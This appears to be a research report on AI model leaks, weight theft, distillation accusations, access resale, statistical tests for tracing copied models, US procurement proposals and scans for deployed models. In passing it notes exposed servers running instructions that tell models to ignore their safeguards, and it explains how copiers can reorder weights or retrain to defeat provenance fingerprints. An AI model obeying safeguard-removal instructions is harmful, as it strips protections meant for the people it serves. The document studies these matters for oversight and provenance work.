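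Comparing two periods has the same problem. All three leaks fall in the first half of the 52 months from August 2022 to early December 2026. If a leak were equally likely to fall in either half, all three would fall in the same half 25% of the time. If one more leak from the second half were discovered, the split would be three to one. A split at least that uneven happens by chance 63% of the time (10 of the 16 possible arrangements), so it would be no evidence of change.

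Using all six leaks makes a decline look more convincing, because six leaks would all fall in the same half of the period by chance only 3% of the time. But the period starts with the first known leak, so that leak had to fall in the first half. Excluding it raises the figure to 6%. Stability AI and Meta also account for four of the six leaks, so the leaks were not independent.

A decline in leaks is plausible. In 2022 and 2023, Meta and Stability AI gave restricted models to many researchers, which created many chances for a leak. A company that publishes its model, or keeps it entirely on its own servers, creates fewer. The known cases are consistent with fewer leaks since 2024 and are not evidence of an increase. They are even weaker evidence about the number of leakers, since most of the people responsible are unknown.

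There is no trend to calculate for weight theft, because there is no confirmed case of someone taking a leading company's weights and keeping them private. Secret thefts could still have become more or less common.

### Did distillation increase, or did companies start looking?

Anthropic had publicly accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude by February 2026, four by June and seven by September. The number of accused companies can rise because more companies distill Claude, because Anthropic detects more of them, or because it names more of those it already knows about.

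Detection and disclosure seem to account for at least part of the rise in accused companies. In September 2026, three US agencies described campaigns by six Chinese companies going back as far as late 2024. Some of the companies that Anthropic first named in the summer may therefore have been distilling American models long before then. The number of accused companies more than doubled in 2026, but the number of distillers could have stayed the same.

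The evidence of a real increase is stronger for the amount of copying than for the number of actors. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in February and 12.1 million over 14 days in July, about 80 times as many. If DeepSeek's activity had not changed and Anthropic detected all of it in July, Anthropic would have detected only about 1.2% of it before February, assuming the earlier figure also covers at least two weeks. Detection that poor is possible but unlikely, since Anthropic had already traced some of the accounts to particular researchers.

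Moonshot's total rose about sevenfold, from 3.4 million exchanges to 23 million. Better detection could explain the whole increase if Anthropic had previously caught only 15% of the exchanges, and the two figures may cover periods of different lengths. Moonshot's rise is therefore much weaker evidence than DeepSeek's.

Anthropic could settle much of the question by running its current detection software on its records from 2025, if it still has them. This would show whether the increase is real or Anthropic missed many distillers at the time. The result would cover only Claude, so a distiller that switched to another company's model would look like one that had stopped.

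Outside testers have also begun to look for distillation. In June 2026 the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios. Outside testers can see how a model behaves but not which accounts collected its training data, so their suspicions are weaker evidence than a developer's records. As more of them test new models, the number of allegations will rise even if copying does not increase.

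Future figures may fall, and the reason would be equally unclear. Anthropic's new defences could make distillers give up, move to another company's model or find a method that Anthropic doesn't recognise.

These figures all leave out hobbyists who train small models on Claude's answers. Some mention Claude in the names of the models they publish, so a researcher could count the accounts that do so each year. The count would miss anyone who hides the source and include some people who use Claude's name only to attract attention.

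### Resale

Bans are the main public evidence about access resellers, but they are a poor measure of how many there are. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, but one network had more than 20,000. If Anthropic bans that network's accounts and then bans 20,000 replacements opened by the same operator, the number of banned accounts doubles but there is still only one reseller. Stricter enforcement can therefore make the trade appear to grow.

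Demand for resold access has probably increased, because restricted models have become more useful and distillers also pay for recorded conversations. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre linked a rise in AI-assisted attacks to resold access, but this measures attacks rather than the number of sellers.

Higher demand can lead to more resellers or to larger ones. Investigators could tell which is happening by recording the shops that advertise on Taobao and Telegram each month and grouping those that share payment details or software. This count would miss resellers who don't advertise openly, and it could still include the same operator more than once, because one operator can run several shops under different names.

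## How can a renamed or copied model be traced to its source?

An investigator who has the weights of two models can usually tell whether one came from the other, even after fine-tuning or compression. A model's hub page is quicker to check, but it contains only what the uploader chose to disclose. A model's answers to questions can raise a strong suspicion that it was copied, and they are often all an outsider can get. No test reliably proves that someone trained a model on another model's outputs.

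### With only the hub page

Uploaders to Hugging Face can add a tag that names a model's parent, but they don't have to. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report on Chinese models that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. It also warned that tracing such derivatives is far harder than locating a piece of equipment.

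Nobody appears to have published how often parent tags are missing or wrong. The closest figure comes from 10a Labs, which could not identify the base model for 6.3% of uncensored models, and uncensored models may not be typical. A tag can also be accurate but incomplete, as when a fine-tuner names Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model as the parent without mentioning Alibaba, Qwen's developer.

Licence text helps less, since almost a third of downloads in 2025 were of models with no documented licence. The configuration file is often more useful because it lists the number of layers, the width of each layer and the size of the vocabulary, none of which ordinary fine-tuning changes. If a supposedly new model has exactly the same dimensions as a Qwen model, it may be a copy, but developers also borrow published designs and train them from scratch. A copied model can also have different dimensions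 from its source, because people can delete layers.

Uploaders sometimes leave an old model name or copyright notice in the files, but anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can remove these with a text editor.

### With the weights

If someone has only renamed a model, its weight files are identical to the original's, and matching checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) will confirm it. Any change to the weights changes the checksum, so tracing an altered copy requires a statistical test.

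*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) sets out the clearest test of whether two models were trained independently. Its null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the two models started training from independent sets of random weights. Two models trained on the same text still satisfy this hypothesis if each started from its own random weights.

The test can rely on the fact that each layer of a model contains thousands of units whose order doesn't matter. Training applies the same rules to every unit, so which one ends up in which position is random. If two developers started independently, unit 57 in one model resembles unit 57 in the other no more than it resembles unit 4,021. But when one developer started from the other's weights, the two units at position 57 still resemble each other.

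The investigator measures how similar the units are, position by position, then shuffles the units of one model and measures again. If *k* of *n* shuffles produce at least as much similarity as the original order, the p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). If none of 999 shuffles does, the p-value is 1/1,000, or 0.001. This means that independent models would produce a result that extreme only once in 1,000 comparisons, not that the probability that the models are independent is 0.001.

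*Independence Tests for Language Models* compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. With so many comparisons, the significance threshold matters. If all 210 pairs were independent, a threshold of 0.05 would produce about ten false alarms on average, and a threshold of 0.001 would produce about 0.2.

### What fine-tuning, compression and merging do to the test

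The tests still worked on one model after long fine-tuning because weights can stay measurably similar to the originals even after large changes. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for no relation. If fine-tuning adds unrelated changes *r* times as large as the original weights, the similarity to the original is 1/√(1 + *r*²). This is 0.995 for changes a tenth as large as the original weights and 0.32 for changes three times as large. Even 0.32 is far above the similarity between two independent tables of a million random weights, which typically differs from 0 by only about 0.001.

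Quantization changes each weight by a small rounding error, so it does little to hide a model's source. Merged models are harder to trace because people usually merge models that already share an ancestor, such as two fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model. A test will show that the merged model is related to both, and to all their other relatives, but not which ones were merged.

A copier can also disguise a model. If someone reorders the units in one layer and makes the matching change in the next, the model still gives the same answers, but a position-by-position comparison no longer reveals the copying. *Independence Tests for Language Models* offers a second test, which runs text through both models and pairs up the units that respond alike. This test also works on models with different designs and can find a single borrowed component. The exact p-values, however, depend on assumptions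 about design and training that a deliberate copier can break.

Another approach is to compare properties that reordering cannot change. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the spectra of particular weight tables. A table's spectrum is its set of singular values, which describe how strongly the table stretches its inputs in different directions. Swapping rows or columns doesn't change them. The method needs only the files, so the investigator doesn't have to run either model. Its tests covered just 29 pairs, and the paper lists larger models, merging and deliberate evasion as open problems. It also warns that two unrelated models in a large registry may happen to have similar fingerprints.

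Some weight tests produce false accusations. *SELF* (2025) reports that REEF, a leading method, often flags independent models as copies, and that a dishonest accuser can exploit another, HuRef, by choosing inputs that make two unrelated models look alike. *SELF* proposes a rival method, so it may overstate these faults. Either way, a neutral tester should choose the inputs and fix the threshold before seeing the results.

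### With only answers

Without the weights, an investigator has to compare the models' answers. One way is to check for a fingerprint, a fixed, meaningless reply that the developer has trained the model to give to a secret phrase. If the reply is a string of eight random digits, an unrelated model has a one in 100 million chance of producing it. But the developer has to plant the fingerprint before release, and later training may erase it.

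Natural fingerprints, which are patterns a model already has, also work for models already in circulation. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) presents LLMPrint, which searches for prompts that a base model answers with an especially distinctive first word, then checks whether a suspect model responds the same way. In tests with five base models and 463 further-trained and 230 quantized suspects, LLMPrint found most of the true derivatives, with a false-alarm rate close to zero.

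Most of the derivatives that LLMPrint missed had lost much of their general ability. Crude retraining can therefore defeat the test, but it also makes the model worse. A more sophisticated method might still evade the test without weakening the model.

A false-alarm rate "close to zero" can still be too high for testing many models. If a test gives no false alarms on 500 unrelated models, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. That is a small risk in a dispute over one model, but someone who ran the same test on 100,000 unrelated models could wrongly flag about 600 as copies.

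Question-based tests can also take a lot of computing time. *Stemma* (2026) proposes a new test and compares it with four earlier methods. One of those would have taken more than 240 days to run in full on a single graphics chip, so the comparison used a reduced version, which may make the older method look worse than it is.

| Test | What the investigator needs | Tested on | Result | Main weakness |
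|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Independence Tests for Language Models* | Weights of both models | 210 pairs | Found every related pair | Exact p-values need assumptions about design and training |
| *Spectral Fingerprinting* | Weights of both models | 29 pairs | Compared with REEF and HuRef | Merging and chance matches |
| LLMPrint | Answers, or answers with probabilities | 693 suspects from five base models | High detection, false alarms near zero | Misses badly degraded derivatives |

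### Why similar answers are weaker evidence

Model Provenance Testing, one of the methods *Stemma* compares, gives two models the same prompts and counts how often they produce the same next token. Whether that count is evidence of a shared origin depends on which unrelated models the investigator chooses for comparison. Suppose the two models agree on 620 of 1,000 prompts. If unrelated models agree 40% of the time, the expected count is 400 with a standard deviation of about 15, so 620 is 14 standard deviations too high, which is overwhelming evidence of a shared origin. But if unrelated models trained on similar text agree 60% of the time, 620 is only 1.3 standard deviations above the expected 600, which could easily be chance.

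Two models can give similar answers because they learned from the same websites, public training sets or teacher model, but independent developers have no similar way to end up with the same billions of random starting weights. A seller can also change a model's answers with hidden instructions. Or it can pass the questions to another company's model, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of doing, in which case the fingerprint would identify the model that answered but reveal nothing about the seller's own weights.

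*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some existing methods choose the most similar candidate, while most others test one pair of models at a time against a threshold set by experiment. A method that always picks the closest candidate will name the wrong parent if the right one isn't among the candidates.

Distillation is the hardest case. A student model that starts from its own random weights meets a weight test's definition of independence, so the test will correctly find it unrelated to its teacher. Investigators can look for the teacher's habits in the student's answers, such as favourite phrases, unusual mistakes or introducing itself by the teacher's name. But a model can also pick up these habits by accident, because the internet is full of text written by AI models. The teacher's owner could get better evidence by giving the teacher's answers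 a slight statistical preference for certain words and testing suspect models for the same preference, though a distiller could weaken that signal by rewriting the answers before training.

### Cursor's Composer and Moonshot's Kimi

In March 2026 Anysphere, the American company that makes the programming tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2. Users found references to Kimi in it and asked for an explanation, and the company then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Outsiders traced the model through a leftover name rather than a statistical test. They could not have compared the weights because Composer is available only through Cursor.

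Cursor's vice president of developer education, Lee Robinson, replied that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. That may fairly describe who did the work, but it has no bearing on whether Composer 2 is a derivative. Cursor later published a paper on its method. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, Cursor took Kimi's open weights, trained them further on a large collection of code, and then used reinforcement learning on simulated programming tasks. Cursor used the same method for Composer 2.5.

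Moonshot, Kimi's owner, had consented to Cursor adapting the model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

The remaining complaint is about credit. Kimi K2.5's licence, like the later Kimi K3 licence, requires the largest commercial products to display the model's name, including when they use a derivative of it. The blogger cozypet argues in *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* that the clause was written for exactly this situation. Cursor's interface showed only "Composer 2", but it is unclear whether this broke the licence, because Cursor's commercial agreement may have had different terms from the public licence.

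In April the chairmen of two House committees opened an investigation into Anysphere and Airbnb and questioned Anysphere about Composer 2, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). Their report came out on 20 November. Neither Anysphere nor the other companies discussed in the report immediately responded to a request for comment, Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

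### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. On 4 July an anonymous account called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the Chinese business site TMTPost.

HonestAGI's main evidence was a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention weights, which control how a model relates the words in a text to one another. HonestAGI measured how widely the weights in each layer were spread, then compared the two models' sequences of measurements. It also found a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

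Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that the lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that Huawei acknowledged using other developers' open-source code, in line with the relevant standards. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy.

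A correlation of 0.927 may not be conclusive, because any two sequences that rise steadily from the first layer to the last will correlate strongly. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, 19, 32, 41 have a correlation of 0.997, although neither was derived from the other. The figure is evidence only to the extent that unrelated models score much lower. Reducing each layer to one number also discards nearly all the detail that an independence test uses.

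The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, and Huawei's statement is consistent with that. The notice doesn't show that Huawei copied the weights.

Huawei's denial is also only a statement. Training logs or early checkpoints would support it much better, and since both models are open-weight, outsiders can run stronger tests without Huawei's help. The published evidence does not prove the accusation. If it were true, Huawei would be at fault for hiding the model's source and falsely claiming to have trained it from scratch, but not for theft or leaking, because Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0, which allows derivatives.

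### Two US proposals on derivative models

A model's origin already matters in copyright and licence disputes. In the United States, it may soon also determine whether a company can sell to the government.

The existing law, Section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, covers AI from DeepSeek, from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and from associated entities, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. Section 1651 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the defence bill for fiscal 2027, would add ten companies: Baidu, Zhipu (Z.ai), Moonshot, 01.AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and Xiaomi. It would also cover any model derived from theirs, meaning one whose weights, parameters or training outputs come "in whole or in material part" from another model through fine-tuning, quantization, distillation, merging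 or any other technique.

Under that definition, Composer 2 would be a banned model because Cursor built it on Kimi. The bill would also classify a company that produces such derivatives as a "covered artificial intelligence company", so Anysphere could fall into the same category as Moonshot. The dispute over Pangu would make no difference, since the bill already names Huawei.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) on 1 October 2026. It would apply to the whole federal government. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) explains that the bill would bar agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern" and from acquiring software that relies on them, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The White House budget office would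 have 60 days after enactment to write the rules.

Both measures were still proposals in mid-October, and neither appears to have become law by early December. The House and Senate have to agree on a single defence bill, so the definition in Section 1651 could change or disappear.

### Could existing tests enforce the definition?

Existing tests suit some of the techniques in Section 1651 much better than others.

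| Technique | If the government has the weights | If it has only answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Strong evidence | Good evidence, unless the model has lost much of its ability |
| Quantization | Strong evidence | Good evidence, with the same exception |
| Merging | Shows shared ancestry, but not always which parents | Uncertain |
| Distillation | None, if the student started from its own random weights | Suggestive at best |

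The words "material part" are hard to apply even to fine-tuning. A p-value of 0.000001 is strong evidence that two models share an origin, but it doesn't measure how much of one came from the other. A model that reused one small component could produce a tiny p-value, while one trained entirely on Qwen's answers might not produce a significant result. Congress or the Pentagon would have to define how much is material, and in what unit. A company might use a figure like Robinson's, a quarter of the computing, to argue that little of its model came from another.

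Including distillation makes the definition very broad. Suppose an American developer trains a new model from scratch, and 2% of its training examples are solutions written by Qwen. The government could not detect this by examining the weights, and the developer might not know either if it bought the examples from a supplier. Honest companies with good records would have to disclose the connection, while companies with poor records would probably avoid doing so.

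Section 1652 of the Senate bill is a more practical tool. It would stop the Pentagon from signing or renewing a contract for AI products unless the contractor submits a list of components, including each model's supplier, origin, lineage and licence. The contractor would also have to be able to provide an updated list within 48 hours of a request. Officials could then test a model against its declared parents and a short list of likely undeclared ones, instead of searching every model on a hub. They could also make access to the weights a condition of the contract, so that they could use the stronger tests on products like Composer.

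The Trump administration has discussed a disclosure rule for companies that don't sell to the government. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the Treasury and the White House science office considered requiring companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash to reveal their use of Chinese models. But a company that buys software from a supplier may not know which model it contains, and so couldn't disclose it.

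## How can copies in use be found?

A download count shows how often people or programs fetched a model's files, not who runs the model. An engineer might download a Qwen model once and copy it to a thousand company servers. An automated test at another company might fetch the same model every night and delete it unused. The hub would record one download by the first company and 365 a year by the second.

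A hub's private logs include details missing from its public download totals, such as the internet addresses that requested a file. But they record nothing after the download, so finding copies in use requires other evidence.

| Where to look | What it shows | What it misses | Who can look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet scans | Model servers that answer strangers | Servers behind a firewall or password | Anyone |
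| Services that route requests | How much text each model processes | Models that companies run themselves | The service, which may publish totals |
| Company disclosures | Which company uses which model, and for what | Companies that nobody asks | Legislators, regulators, journalists |
| Software inventories | The models inside a product | Models that a supplier doesn't declare | The company and its customers |
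| File-sharing networks and forums | Who is offering a leaked file | Copies that people keep to themselves | Anyone, within limits |

### Scanning the internet

Ollama is a free program for running models on one's own computer. By default it accepts requests only from the same machine, but changing one setting lets anyone on the internet use it without a password. A scanner tries one internet address after another and requests a list of models from every Ollama server that responds.

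For *Silent Brothers*, security researchers at SentinelLABS ran a scan with Censys, a company that maps the internet. Over 293 days in 2025, they received answers from 175,108 computers running Ollama in 130 countries. Just over 30% were in China, according to The Mainstream's *Study uncovers massive global exposure of unsecured Ollama AI servers* (2026). Meta's Llama was the most common model family, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2.

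The number of hosts online at any one time was much lower. About 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the activity, while about 63,000 (36% of the total) appeared only once. Some of those may be the same computers counted under different addresses, because home internet providers often change a customer's address.

The ranking of models is also uncertain. Ollama labels a model's family by its design, so a small DeepSeek model built on Qwen2 is labeled Qwen2. If SentinelLABS relied on those labels, its ranking is weak evidence of which developer's version people were running. The scan found 201 hosts with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards, which is a minimum because many servers don't reveal their instructions.

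An earlier count gives a higher total because it includes more kinds of software. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found 320,102 services in April 2025. The United States had 111,728 and China 56,593. The total includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, which programmers use for many kinds of work, and tens of thousands of chat interfaces that may connect to a model hosted elsewhere. About 172,000 of the services are programs that run or serve models, and 155,423 of those are Ollama.

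Results also depend on the search engine. In September 2025, Cisco's security researchers found only 1,139 Ollama hosts through Shodan, whereas FOFA had listed more than 155,000 five months earlier, so Shodan was probably missing nearly all of them. The newsletter insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, reports that the same Shodan search found over 25,000 in April 2026, and argues that better indexing cannot explain the whole increase. That may be right, but the first count was probably so incomplete that the increase is poor evidence that more people were running models.

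Finding a host doesn't identify its owner. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method. The address of a host in a commercial data centre usually leads to the cloud company instead of the customer. Amazon hosted 88,257 of the services that Hou and colleagues found, and about two-thirds of all the services had no valid domain name.

Scans mostly find servers that their owners left open through carelessness or shared on purpose. A company that keeps its models behind a login won't appear in them, however many customers it serves.

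The legal risk of scanning depends on what the scanner asks a server to do. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans access to a computer without authorisation. In 2022 a federal appeals court found in hiQ v. LinkedIn that the ban probably doesn't cover public web pages. By the same reasoning, reading a list of models from a server with no password is probably lawful in the United States. Sending the models prompts is riskier because it uses the owner's chips and electricity, and copying a private model could be weight theft. In Britain, unauthorised access can be a crime even if the computer has no password.

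### Traffic through routing services

OpenRouter records the model, the time and the number of tokens for each request it passes on. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic without access to the text. Open-weight models processed about a third of the tokens by late 2025. Chinese open models averaged 13% of tokens over the year but reached nearly 30% in some weeks.

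OpenRouter's token counts are much closer to actual use than download counts are, because customers pay for most of the tokens. In October 2026 the three most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

OpenRouter's data exclude models that companies run on their own servers and requests sent directly to a developer. Aubakirova and colleagues, who all work for OpenRouter or the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, still call it a representative view of how people use language models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts OpenRouter's traffic at 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion by October 2026. A model can therefore gain tokens on OpenRouter just because OpenRouter gains customers.

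OpenRouter knows which accounts use which models, but gives outsiders only totals. It bases its figures by country on billing addresses, so a multinational that pays from one office counts as a customer in only one country. OpenRouter also sorts a sample of prompts by topic, using those from customers who allow this in return for a discount. A government that wanted customers' names would normally need a subpoena or similar order.

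### Papers and military tenders

Some users name their models in public, as scientists usually do in their papers. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for model names. A simple word search would have returned far too many papers, because "solar" rarely means the language model SOLAR and many papers mention a model without using it. Dunivin therefore trained software to tell use from mention, which it did correctly 89% of the time, and identified 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 as using a model.

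Among the 2026 papers that used only one family of models, 44.2% used OpenAI's GPT, 22.0% Qwen and 8.6% Llama. Papers also list their authors' employers, so this method shows who uses a model as well as how many do. After adjusting for other factors, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model, against 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. But papers appear months after the work, and most companies never publish any.

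Public tenders can reveal models that scans can't reach. A Chinese military project called for models from four Chinese developers to run on a network with no internet connection, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). However, a tender doesn't show whether the buyer installed the models it asked for.

### The House investigation

The military records come from the November 2026 report by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China. Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash supplied documents and briefings for the report. The committees concluded that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that "much of that use is hard to track".

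Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It said it could replace most of them almost immediately but might need six months to replace one that is part of a larger system.

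Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreements with them, so an investigator looking for payments to Alibaba would have found none. Moonshot, however, had authorised Anysphere to build Composer 2 on Kimi.

The investigation is good evidence about these three companies, because the details come from their own documents and written answers, but weaker evidence about the rest of the economy. The committees call the three "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), and chose them after their use of Chinese models had attracted attention. The report also cites China's 41% share of hub downloads, but that figure doesn't separate American companies from other downloaders.

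Other cases suggest that the committees are right about how widespread the practice is. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency, uses a heavily retrained version of Qwen. In September, Reuters found that a US government website used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

The two chairmen who produced the report, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, are Republicans who stated their policy aim before the investigation ended. In July, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) quoted them as saying that federal policy should scrutinise reliance on Chinese models and strengthen American alternatives. On the day the report came out, they urged President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans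 urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Their policy aim is a reason to trust the report more on what DoorDash deployed than on what the Chinese government intends.

In one group of the report's 12 recommendations, headed "Know What Is Running", the chairmen propose a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models in a product. They would also bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Such a ban would be hard to enforce without these records.

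The report draws on the September advisory by the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency. WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026), a notice for water utilities, gives the advisory's number as AA26-251A and names StepFun and Z.ai among the six accused companies. The advisory concerns how these companies allegedly distilled American models, not who runs the resulting models. It gives American businesses a reason to check whether they use Qwen or Kimi, but it doesn't accuse those that do of anything.

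### The plan to make companies disclose

The Trump administration has discussed a disclosure rule that would require companies using Chinese models to say so on their websites. Three unnamed people told Reuters in November that officials wanted to discourage the use of such models without imposing restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. Moolenaar welcomed the idea, but it was unclear whether it had much support or would lead to a formal rule.

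China's embassy in Washington objected that turning trade and technology into political issues would "only stifle global AI advances". Airbnb did not oppose the plan in its statement to Reuters. It said it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs a limited number of Chinese ones through approved US providers, which keep its data separate. A notice saying only "we use Chinese AI" would not distinguish Airbnb from a company that sends its customers' data to a server in China.

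A more detailed notice could address this objection by naming the model, what it does and where it runs. Companies could challenge the rule in court as compelled speech. US courts are generally more lenient towards rules that require plain facts, so the outcome could depend on the wording. The plan also wouldn't help locate leaked models or American ones.

### Software inventories

An inventory lists the models inside a company's products, ideally with each one's version, source and licence. Staff can compile it by searching the company's servers for model files, comparing their checksums with those of known releases and asking suppliers about the rest. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for listing software components, have fields for AI models.

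Companies can inventory the AI models in their own systems without anyone's permission. A customer needs a contract that entitles it to this information from a supplier, and the US government can set such terms for its own suppliers. No general US law requires private companies to keep an inventory of models.

Small uses are easy to miss. DoorDash's count of 25 model families includes only those above its $5,000 threshold, and an engineer's experiment on a laptop would cost far less. Products bought from other companies are a bigger problem. A bank that uses Cursor might list Composer 2 as an American model from Anysphere, which is true but omits Kimi, the Chinese model it was built on. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research that found the same weakness in country-of-origin labels. An inventory therefore needs to include the models that each listed model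 was built on.

### Watching for leaked weights

Finding leaked models requires a different kind of search because the people who run them have a reason to hide. The models usually spread through BitTorrent and 4chan, which outsiders can observe.

BitTorrent gives each shared package an identifier computed from its contents. Anyone with the identifier can look up which internet addresses are currently sharing that package, and can repeat the search every hour to see how fast a leak is spreading. The results leave out people who have finished downloading and disconnected, and show only the privacy service's address for people who use one. A new compressed version of the model will have a different identifier, so it needs a separate search.

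Observers don't need to download the model to do this, and they should avoid doing so because BitTorrent programs normally upload pieces of a file while downloading it, which would make the observer another distributor of the leak. In Europe, data protection law can apply to a list of internet addresses. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that copyright owners may record the addresses of people who share their works if the recording is justified and proportionate. A developer whose model has leaked has a stronger case for recording addresses than an outsider does.

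Observers can search forums for model names, unusual file sizes and links. Public boards such as 4chan are easy to monitor, but invitation-only groups are not. Buying a stolen model to prove that it is real may break trade secret law. Many offers are fake, such as the malicious files that circulated as SDXL. A model's owner can quickly check a suspected leak against its own files, but outsiders usually have to wait for the owner to confirm it, as Mistral did with miqu.

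## What would a standing register of these actors contain?

A register would need one record for each actor and one for each act, such as a release, a leak or an accusation of distillation, with the evidence and a judgement of its quality. Nobody appears to run one that covers all six types of actor. Several organisations maintain parts of one, mostly lists of open models and reports of AI incidents, and a small institute could build on their work.

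### Which actors to include

The institute would treat everyone under one ultimate owner as a single actor, so Alibaba's Qwen and Wan accounts would share a record. It would keep separate records for acts, so that one actor could have several roles. Alibaba would appear both as a confirmed releasing developer and as an alleged distiller, and someone counting releasing developers would not count the allegation by mistake.

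| Type | Condition for inclusion | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing developer | Publishes the weights of its own model, which reaches 200 downloads | One per ultimate owner |
| Repackager | Publishes a derivative that reaches 200 downloads | One per account, published mainly as a total |
| Leaker | The owner confirms the leak, or a trusted tester matches the file to the original | One unknown actor per leak, until evidence links two leaks |
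| Thief | The owner, a court or a government confirms the theft | One per theft, with the same exception |
| Distiller | The model's owner or a government names it and describes the evidence | "Alleged" until the distiller admits it or a court agrees |
| Access reseller | An investigator documents the offer, or an owner traces accounts to one operator | One per operator, however many accounts |

The minimum of 200 downloads comes from Longpre and colleagues. A much lower minimum lets in spam. Lambert and Brand counted only derivatives with more than five downloads, and a burst of spam in June 2024 still distorted their figures. Some developers publish through BitTorrent or their own websites, where nobody counts downloads, so the institute would need to add them to the register by hand.

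The register would also need a rule for deciding when a developer has stopped releasing open models. It could mark developers as dormant after 12 months without a new one and as gone after 24, so that a long pause like Meta's would not count as an exit followed by a new entry.

### Two invented records

The developer, the leaker and the models in this table are all fictional.

| Field | A releasing developer | A leak |
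|---|---|---|
| Actor | Norrvik AI, with two hub accounts | Unidentified, recorded as "Leaker A" |
| Type | Releasing developer | Leaker |
| Owner's consent | Yes | No |
| Country | Sweden | Unknown |
| How assigned | Headquarters | Not assigned; the model's owner is Irish |
| First act | 14 March 2025: released Norr-1 | 2 May 2026: posted Calder-3 on a public forum |
| Last act | 9 October 2026: released Norr-3 | Same |
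| Most capable model | Norr-3, 210 days behind the best closed models | Calder-3, 300 days behind |
| Origin of the model | Trained from scratch, according to the developer | Trained by its owner, Brackwater Systems |
| Evidence | Hub page, company announcement, weight files | Owner's statement and takedown notice |
| Confidence in the act | High | High |
| Confidence in the actor's identity | High | None |
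| Reply | Developer corrected one date | Owner confirmed the leak |
| Last checked | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |

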